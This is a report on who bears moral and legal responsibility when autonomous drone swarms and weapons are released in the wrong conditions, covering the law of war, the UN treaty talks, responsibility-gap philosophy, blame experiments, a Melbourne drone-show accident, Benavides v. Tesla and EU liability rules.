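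They do disagree about foreseeability. With any weapon, an operator who couldn't have foreseen a harm has a good defence. But someone who knows that a weapon is unpredictable can foresee that it may do something unlawful, even without knowing what. On that view, releasing it among civilians is itself a failure of precaution. This supports Schmitt on the commander's duty, though it wouldn't prove intent under Article 30.

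Neither Ukrainian case is a clear example of the gap. Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Someone who releases drones with that expectation intends to kill whoever is in the area, and the legal question is who was there. In Zaporizhzhia, people sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A clearer example would be a well-tested drone that was sent against tanks in an empty valley, crossed its boundary after hours of jamming, and attacked a school bus.

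Oktenli's Lieber Institute article takes a position between the two. He cites a 2022 study by Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, which gives four reasons why accountability is difficult: states disagree about how the rules apply, software can be unpredictable, many people contribute, and a commander may not be able to foresee what the system will do. Oktenli sees only the last as partly an engineering problem. He thinks the law doesn't need rewriting but has to apply earlier, when designers decide how the swarm will combine its readings. This would help with new weapons, but not if a unit changes the settings at the front.

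### What designers can be liable for

A designer can commit a war crime, but ordinary mistakes rarely amount to one. An engineer who programs a drone to attack civilians could be liable as a participant in the attack. Someone who supplies the software can be liable for assisting a crime, but under the International Criminal Court's statute, only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who trained a recognition model badly, or left out a warning about farm vehicles, had no such purpose. The court also can't try companies.

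A designer can become an operator during a war. A manufacturer's employee who travels to the front, sets the search area and launches the drones makes an operator's decisions and takes on the legal duties that go with them.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz criticises the text that government experts prepared for the treaty talks because it assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. He wants companies to be liable, and states to have enforceable obligations if they field unpredictable weapons. Without such rules, a victim making a claim against a manufacturer has to rely on national civil law, and an army with a faulty product has to rely mainly on its contract.

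### National rules and the treaty talks

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they can do much of this before launch. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commanders' and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input.

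Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. The directive exempts some kinds, including certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without the agreement of Congress or any other country.

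In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. They would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians, and require a person to supervise them and be able to intervene. The Bakhmut drones, as their maker described them, would fall under the ban on attacking people. The Swedish drone attacked a vehicle while a pilot stood by, so it might be permissible in a place without civilians.

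States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles that require humans to retain responsibility. A group of government experts later received a mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

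Supporters of a treaty then tried to move from discussion to negotiation. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed a slower schedule of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, but such a vote can't override the convention's consensus rule.

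The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST, the United States, Russia and others blocked it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The conference instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and left open whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

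*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss foreign ministry release that called the result "a significant step forward". The step is small, since the experts may now draft an instrument but could already formulate elements of one. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council, in the words of the statement's title, that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

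When the drafting ends, the expert group will recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol. Under the convention, a new protocol binds only the states that consent to it, so the United States and Russia could let others adopt one without joining it themselves.

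## Who is to blame when the conditions were wrong

A person can normally be blamed for a harm only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, the risks. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes a responsible person as one who knows the facts surrounding an action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. People who release a swarm give up much of this control and often lack some of the knowledge. Some philosophers conclude that autonomous machines can do harm for which nobody deserves blame. A release decision is a good test of that conclusion because a person chose when and where to release the swarm.

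### How a machine could leave nobody to blame

Matthias argues that the operating manual determines who is responsible for what an ordinary machine does. The manual specifies how the machine behaves in normal use, which gives the operator control of it, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is solely to blame, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles don't explode in normal use.

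A machine that learns while it works upsets this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground, records how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, and that the rover relied on experience it gained on Mars. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable, so the designer has to permit them. Matthias concludes that society must either do without such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

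In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who is responsible. If the programmers warned that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. Even without a warning, the programmers can't control a system that learns and makes its own choices, any more than parents control their grown-up children. The commander didn't choose the target. Nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so using such a weapon is unfair either to its victims or to an officer who takes the blame for something beyond their control.

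Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. An officer who orders artillery fire, for example, knows that a shell may land off target. Sparrow's argument depends on machines that choose in some stronger sense, and it's doubtful that today's swarms do. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss says a responsible system would have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions. She doesn't believe current systems meet these criteria.

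Sparrow compares machines that are neither simple tools nor fully responsible agents to child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't bear full responsibility. He thinks this makes it hard to hold commanders responsible for what the children do. But most people would strongly blame an adult who armed children and sent them into a town, at least for sending them.

### What changes when someone chose the time and place

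Matthias's account of the manual already covers many releases. If the manual for the site-finding robots says "no open ditches" and the operator releases them beside one, the operator is responsible, having had both the knowledge and the choice. If the designer knew about the danger and left it out of the manual, responsibility returns to the designer. Matthias allows for this in a note about lifts that learn from passenger traffic, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising their dangers.

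There is a gap in responsibility only if the manual was adequate, the operator followed it, and the swarm still did harm in a way nobody could have predicted. When people say the conditions were wrong, they usually mean a problem somebody could have measured or asked about, such as a strong wind or a misplaced boundary.

The site-finding colony follows fixed rules and doesn't learn, but its emergent behaviour can be just as hard to predict in detail. A designer who runs it a thousand times can still find out how often it fails in fields of a certain kind. Knowing about an unreasonable risk is enough to make someone blameworthy for taking it. A driver who speeds past a school is at fault even though most drivers who do so hit nobody. Matthias's argument is least convincing where he dismisses failure rates. He writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, this is no guarantee against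 errors and doesn't help to settle who is responsible.

Several philosophers have developed this thought into a reply to Sparrow. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region controls whether anything there is at risk, but not whether the weapon hits one particular lorry, because the same order could easily have led it to another target or to none. Similarly, someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night is still to blame for hitting a car, even though they can't choose which one.

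This reply fits swarms well, because the operator of a hundred robots rarely controls what any one of them does. It also means the operator has to justify exposing these people to this risk on this occasion. The same reasoning applies to whoever sets the schedule, because a company that plans hundreds of slightly risky shows can expect an injury eventually, even though no pilot can expect one on a particular night.

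The best objection is that someone can control a risk without being to blame for the harm that results. A mountain rescue leader may send out a team for good reasons and lose one of its members in an avalanche. The leader owes the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology, but did nothing wrong. The same can be true of a careful release. The reply therefore shows that someone must answer for the decision, but not that someone is always at fault. The reply also needs a limit on how remote a harm can be, since anyone who starts a car creates some risk of a fatal collision. A release rule can help by stating in advance which risks are acceptable.

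### When nobody is at fault

A harm without a culprit may not be a problem. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology has created a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. The main difficulty is that a practice can adapt badly. If people get used to blaming whoever pressed the button, they will always find someone to blame, but that person may not deserve it.

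Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a different case for accepting some gaps, which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes and criticises. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this as long as engineers keep the risk as low as feasible. Matthias agrees that ordinary accidents can happen without anyone being at fault, and that society then shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because engineers know a great deal about what reasonable care requires in building a bridge, but it's still unclear what it requires with AI. This objection is particularly strong for swarms, which have very little commercial history.

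Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails someone, and leaving them to a machine can spare a person the burden. An example might be choosing which of two casualties to rescue when a swarm can reach only one. But an organisation could use the same argument to avoid a decision it ought to make and defend, such as how the swarm should rank casualties.

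### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the debate has confused four problems. They add that the difficulty predates learning machines, because large bureaucracies have long done harm that no single employee could have prevented. The examples in the table apply their categories to swarms.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took proper care, but a robot still injured a walker |
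| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain to others what they did and why | The operator can't tell the walker why the robots turned |
| Public accountability | An explanation from a public body to citizens | A fire service can't say why its drones skipped a street, because a contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The crew knows the wind limit but hasn't the training or the authority to enforce it |

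A detailed log may explain an accident in which nobody was at fault. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that people under stress have always made opaque decisions, and that an AI system can keep a more objective record of the information considered and the options rejected. Such a record provides evidence for holding a commander to account, but it doesn't make the system predictable, and DKI APCSS considers unpredictability the real ethical problem.

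For release decisions, active responsibility matters most, because it concerns what people do before anyone gets hurt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but have too little training or can't resist pressure from their superiors. The best objection to calling this a "gap" is that if a crew can't refuse to launch, somebody withheld the training or applied the pressure, and that person may well be to blame.

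Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design for meaningful human control. As Longo explains it, the system must respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, and at least one responsible person or institution must understand the system's abilities, its possible effects and their own part in producing them. A swarm can easily fail the second requirement, because its designer and its operator may each understand only half of this.

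### When a group makes the decision

An organisation can do something that none of its members would have chosen. Suppose three managers must decide whether to approve a release. The rule requires the wind, the site and the swarm all to be satisfactory, and the managers vote on each condition separately.

| Manager | Wind satisfactory? | Site satisfactory? | Swarm satisfactory? | Would this person release? |
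|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Site | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Technical | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

Every condition passes two votes to one, so the release goes ahead even though all three managers oppose it. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of conflict a discursive dilemma. Defenders of group responsibility conclude that the committee should answer as a body. It can admit the mistake, compensate the victims and change its procedure by adding a final vote on the release itself.

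They apply the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. Armed forces normally use a weapon within a hierarchy that makes decisions together, so the unit can be responsible even if no member is. If a commander releases a weapon with no supervision, the commander is responsible, much like someone who lets trained attack dogs run free near a village. Schulzke also looks for the solution in the military chain of command in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*.

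Holding a group responsible works less well when the swarm's designer, buyer and operator belong to different organisations. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that people who have only a machine in common lack the moral connection that would make them responsible as a group. They also join, leave and change roles, so it may be unclear what each contributed. A company or an army unit is a much better candidate for group responsibility than everyone who ever worked on the swarm.

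Group responsibility can also let individuals avoid blame. Each of the three managers could point out that they voted against one of the conditions. But each also accepted a procedure that allowed the release, and any of them could have objected before the launch. Even if the committee is blamed, the inquiry should still examine what its members did.

A simpler way to ensure that somebody answers is to appoint that person beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility for a machine's future actions in exchange for the prestige of a high office. This would give victims a person to approach, but someone can agree to take the blame without deserving it. The arrangement is reasonable if the person can stop the release, but an organisation that makes a junior operator sign without that power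 is choosing a scapegoat.

### Blaming the person nearest the controls

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure caused by the wider system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by harming a person.

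Longo describes how designers can say that they built only an early framework, testers that the system met every requirement, and managers that they relied on expert advice. The operator, who acted last, finds it harder to blame someone else. Requiring a person to approve what a system does can make this worse. Longo cites research suggesting that such requirements may encourage people to approve decisions without real scrutiny, while moving responsibility from institutions to frontline staff.

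According to Longo, effective oversight requires the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An operator who can't see the wind at flying height lacks the information, and one whose commands arrive five seconds too late lacks the power. Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person would probably have done the same in that position. If so, replacing the operator won't prevent the next accident, and severe blame is probably unfair. But the idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse an operator who had the information, time and authority to act and failed to use them.

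Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined useful terms for these faults in *Humans and Automation* (1997). "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, so that people monitor it badly or stop thinking for themselves. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate a task without sufficiently considering how this affects the people who have to work with the automation.

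A pilot who assumes that the software would have objected to a dangerous wind is relying on it too much, which Parasuraman and Riley call misuse. A company that buys 500 drones, reduces the crew and leaves the remaining members with 500 separate error messages is abusing automation. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse. An investigator who finds that an operator trusted the software too much should therefore also find out who gave the operator reason to trust it.

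### How people assign blame in experiments

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. One driver steered and another could override the steering, and the researchers varied which driver was human and which was a machine. In some stories, only the second driver made a mistake, by taking over when the first was steering safely. In others, both made mistakes, because the first steered towards the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene.

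When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation.

A bad release often involves mistakes on both sides, as when an operator launches in too strong a wind and the software gives no useful warning. If the result for cars also holds for swarms, the public will tend to blame the operator too much and the product too little. It may well not hold, because the car stories had two drivers with clear roles, whereas a swarm has many agents, and its designer and deploying organisation may be far away.

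In an experiment reported in *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz described to participants a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would put a child at risk. Cancelling the strike would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or another AI system had to decide whether to launch. More than 80% of the participants included in the analysis said the missile should be launched, regardless of who was deciding. But they blamed people and machines differently, depending on whether the decision was to launch or cancel. The researchers suggest that participants saw the pilot as part of a military hierarchy, which could help justify the decision, and were less ready to see a machine that way.

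Many participants were unwilling to judge a machine. About 72% were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, but only 51% about the autonomous drone. The results on blame therefore come from the people who found the question reasonable. The dilemma also concerned a choice of target during a mission, so it is weak evidence of how people would judge the person who launched the drone.

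Luck can distort blame too. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), participants rated the same medical or other decision as better when it turned out well. The crew in Orlando will seem worse than the crew in Melbourne because a drone hit a child there, but where a falling drone lands is partly luck. A fair judgement of each launch has to rest on what the people involved knew, and could have found out, beforehand.

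None of these experiments can show who deserves blame. They can reveal which biases a manager, a journalist or a jury should watch for.

### Five ways for a release condition to fail

Who should answer depends largely on why the swarm was released in the wrong conditions. The table gives a starting point for five common situations.

| What happened | Who should mainly answer | For what | What would change the verdict |
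|---|---|---|---|
| The limit was stated and visible, but the operator ignored it | The operator | Knowingly taking a forbidden risk | An emergency that justified it, or managers who routinely tolerated such releases |
| The limit was stated but hard to notice | The designer and the deploying organisation | Poor warning and poor training | Proof that the operator knew about the limit |
| Nobody stated the limit, though testing would have revealed it | The designer | Inadequate testing, or silence about the results | Use that the designer had clearly ruled out |
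| The organisation pressed for release | The managers responsible for the pressure, and to a lesser extent the operator | Taking away a real chance to refuse | A right to refuse that operators had used before without penalty |
| Nobody could have foreseen the problem | Nobody deserves blame, but the organisation should explain and make amends | Finding the cause, helping the victims and changing the rule | An earlier incident or a warning that someone had dismissed |

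An operator who ignores a clear limit has the knowledge and control that blame requires, but others may also be at fault. If crews exceed the limit every week and managers praise them for never cancelling, the managers have in effect replaced the written limit with a looser one.

A hidden limit is different because a warning works only if it reaches the person who needs it. Sparrow argues that once a weakness is disclosed, whoever deploys the weapon is responsible for it. This argument is sound for an army that has read and understood the warning, but much weaker for an operator who received a 300-page manual on the morning of the launch. The designer should put the limit where a busy person will see it, and the organisation should make sure its operators know it.

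When nobody has stated the limit, the designer's blame depends on how much testing it would have taken to find it. A designer who tested the site-finding colony only in its easy environments and sold it for use anywhere would deserve blame for the failures in hard ones, because a few more simulations would have revealed them. The designer would deserve much less blame for missing a rare combination of wind, dust and radio interference after testing widely.

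Pressure to release rarely comes as an order. A manager can leave the operator formally free to refuse but arrange things so that refusing means disappointing a client, losing a bonus and explaining the decision to the chief executive. The worse the consequences of refusing would have been for the operator, the more of the blame belongs to whoever created them. Managers who made it unpleasant to report bad conditions can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody told them.

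People often call a problem unforeseeable too quickly. The operator may have had no way to foresee a problem that another customer had already reported to the designer. As with armed drones, an organisation can foresee that a swarm may behave unpredictably. If it releases such a swarm close to a crowd, it deserves blame for the short distance, even if the fault that sends a drone into the crowd is new. A harm is blameless only if the fault was unforeseeable and the organisation had set sensible outer limits. After the first such accident the cause is known, so nobody who could have learned of it can still call it unforeseeable.

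### A judgement on the Docklands launch

The Docklands accident in Melbourne combines several of these situations. The Australian investigators did not assign blame, so what follows is this report's own moral judgement, based on the facts they published.

The company that ran the show deserves the largest share of the blame. Its checklists, its training and the pilot's double workload all made a bad launch more likely. The people responsible for them could have seen this without knowing the weather on the night, and they had weeks to reconsider, whereas the crew had minutes. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, this was abuse of automation.

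The pilot deserves some blame, but much less than a short account of the accident would suggest. The pilot launched despite doubts about the wind at show height, exceeded the legal height limit, and should have known about the test flight described in their own plan. But a more senior colleague had dismissed those doubts, and another pilot with the same workload, checklists and colleagues might well have launched too. It would be unfair to blame the pilot for overlooking a wind display that nobody had pointed out.

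The copilot, who was also the company's chief remote pilot, bears at least as much blame as the pilot for the decision to launch. A chief pilot should have treated the pilot's doubt as a reason to measure the wind aloft, and this one had approved the plan that described how to do it. The copilot's lack of recent practice is a partial excuse, but a chief pilot is well placed to notice that and ask for a replacement.

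Damoda, the manufacturer, had published a clear wind limit, but its system displayed dangerous wind without an alarm. A designer should expect a busy crew to miss such a display. Damoda deserves criticism for this design, but its share of the blame for the lost drones is uncertain because an alarm might not have prevented the accident.

The port authority and the client added to the time pressure, but they were entitled to want a show at the agreed time, and the company could have told them no. Any members of the public who were on the nearby jetty have the strongest complaint, because the exclusion zone was too small to protect them even in a permitted wind. The business that took the risk bore most of the loss of the drones.

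This verdict doesn't need to leave a responsibility gap, because the drones followed their programmed paths until the wind overpowered them, and people could have discovered the danger beforehand. New facts could still change how the blame is divided. If the chief executive had ordered the pilot to fly regardless, most of the pilot's share would pass to the chief executive. If the pilot had seen the display reach 9.9 metres per second while the swarm was still over the launch site and sent it out over the harbour anyway, the pilot's share would be much larger.

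## How civil law divides liability between users and makers

A court can order a company to pay for an injury even if nobody there deserves blame, and a person who deserves a great deal of blame may pay nothing because an employer or insurer pays instead. In the University of Bern interview about drone crashes, the computer scientist Sebastiano Panichella says that users answer for improper use and manufacturers for poor design. But a release in the wrong conditions often involves both a bad decision and a product that made the decision easy, and a court then has to divide the loss between user and maker.

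### A delivery swarm in too much wind

Suppose a courier company releases 60 delivery drones from its depot. The maker's wind limit for the drones is 10 metres per second, but the wind at flying height is 14. One drone drifts over a street, falls and injures a cyclist, whose lost earnings and care costs total £500,000.

The courier owes a duty of care to people under its drones, so to win a negligence claim, the cyclist has to show that it took less care than a reasonable operator would have and that this caused her injury. In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a rough test of reasonable care. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

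B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Say that sending up a test drone costs £50 and cuts the chance of such an injury from 1 in 1,000 launches to 1 in 10,000. It then prevents an average loss of 0.0009 × £500,000, or £450 per launch, so skipping it is negligent.

The courier normally has to pay for its operator's negligence, and it may also be negligent itself, for instance if its schedule left no time for the test. But if the drone had a cracked motor that would have failed even in calm air, the wind did not cause the injury. The cyclist then has to seek compensation from the maker or whoever maintained the drone.

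A product defect claim concerns the drone instead of the launch. The cracked motor would be a manufacturing defect, because that drone differed from its design. A design defect affects every drone of the type. Many American courts test for one by asking whether a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer at an acceptable cost. If the control software already calculates the wind speed, as it did in the Melbourne drone show, the maker could have programmed it to refuse a launch above the limit, and would need a good reason for not doing so.

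The cyclist may also argue that the maker failed to warn the courier, perhaps because the limit appeared only on page 212 of the manual. She then has to show that a better warning would have made a difference. The Melbourne investigators left open whether an alert would have stopped the launch, but a civil court has to decide whether it more probably than not would have.

The maker will reply that the courier misused the drones. This is a weak defence if the misuse was foreseeable, and a maker can easily foresee that a busy crew will sometimes launch in wind a little above the limit. The defence would be much stronger if the crew had disconnected the wind sensor and launched in a storm.

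Finally, the court may find several parties at fault. Suppose it assigns 60% to the courier, 30% to the maker and 10% to the cyclist, who rode past a barrier. She bears her own £50,000. If the courier is bankrupt and uninsured, the rest depends on the legal system:

| Rule | What the maker pays | What the cyclist receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | £150,000 | £150,000 |
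| Joint and several liability | £450,000 | £450,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the cyclist can collect everything she is owed from either the courier or the maker, and whichever company pays must then recover the other's share. If the courier is bankrupt, the maker, not the cyclist, bears the courier's share of the loss.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The closest well-known verdict on a system used outside its intended conditions concerns a single car. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, on 25 April 2019 when his Model S went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h). He had bent to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside,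 killing Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Angulo.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways with controlled access but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, in effect asking them to enforce the operational design domain in software. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and accepted that he was at fault.

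In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It put total compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. They make up 82% of what Tesla owes and are the part most likely to be reduced or overturned on appeal.

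Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported Tesla's first attempt to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom denied the request in February 2026, holding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, where the case was still pending in summer 2026.

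The appeal has drawn in groups and officials with a wider interest in the rule. In *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that aren't standard in the industry. If the court accepts this, a swarm maker could defend leaving out a wind lockout by showing that its competitors do the same. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of the same three states want the judgment reversed, or the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. Based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, that limit would be about $128 million.

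The verdict shows that a maker can owe a large sum even when the jury considers the user twice as responsible, though it doesn't bind other courts and may be overturned. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement and that dozens of similar cases are still in the courts.

McGee was in the car and could have braked. The operator of a released swarm often can't intervene, so a jury would have to concentrate on the launch and on what the software allowed. It would probably also have to consider the training and schedule set by a company on the user's side. Either difference could greatly change each party's share of liability.

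### The new European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, even if they injure someone years later. But a substantially modified product counts as new, so a major software update could bring an old swarm under the new rules.

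Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on a drone or in the cloud, and its developer is a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider reasonably foreseeable use, not just the use described in the manual. The directive's preamble, which guides courts in interpreting its articles, makes several points that matter for swarms:

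- A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
- Foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration.
- A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.
- A product that relies on an internet connection may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails.

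The point about unexpected behaviour nearly rules out emergent behaviour as an excuse. The maker of the delivery swarm could still argue that its drones were as safe as anyone could expect, because it stated the limit clearly, sounded an alarm and required a deliberate override. If the court agrees, the drones aren't defective, and the cyclist has no claim under the directive. The directive doesn't cover the user's negligence, so she would have to sue the courier under national law.

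If the drones are defective, the courier's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. Only the victim's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce it. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla owed a third of the $129 million in compensatory damages. Under the directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the full amount, although European courts usually award less. The maker could then try to recover part of the money from the user under national law. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer.

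An injured person rarely has the logs or the test results. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it holds, with protection for trade secrets. She still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes some of this in certain situations:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
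|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
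| Proof is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of the complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works. Under the preamble, a product is also presumed defective if it lacks a log that the law requires. For a swarm whose behaviour arises from thousands of interactions, these rules may matter as much as the definition of a defect.

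A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Proving that the manufacturer itself didn't know is not enough. Member states may remove this defence for some kinds of product.

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and damage to data they don't use professionally. A company that lost 427 show drones in a harbour couldn't use it to recover their cost. The directive also doesn't cover privacy breaches or purely financial losses, which are among the most likely harms from software agents.

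### What the EU AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system professionally, which for a swarm is usually the organisation that releases it.

For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, test it, keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The instructions must describe the system's limits and the foreseeable misuse that could make it dangerous. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. The deployer must also assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority to do it. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used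 as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider. Breaking these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

A deployer becomes a provider if it sells a high-risk system under its own name, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). For example, an office that starts using ordinary scheduling agents to decide which emergency calls get an ambulance first would take on the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to supply information to the new one, but the law firm Steptoe notes an exception if the original provider had expressly ruled out such a change.

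These high-risk duties don't yet apply. Legislators postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some in critical infrastructure and emergency services
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

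Many robot swarms will never come under the full set of duties. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the same amendment moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, and it must take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules. The delivery drones will therefore fall mainly under aviation law.

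The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of "safety component". AI counts as one only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended only to make a swarm more efficient does not count, even if it also affects how close the robots come to people.

The Act gives victims no right to compensation. A provider's breach can help a claimant prove a defect under the product directive, but a deployer's breach matters only under national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI prove fault, but abandoned it in 2025.

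### Britain's rules for self-driving vehicles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how a vehicle drives before the government authorises the vehicle to drive itself. The government assesses the vehicle for the places and circumstances in which people are meant to use its self-driving feature. Withholding safety information from regulators, or giving them false information, can be a crime.

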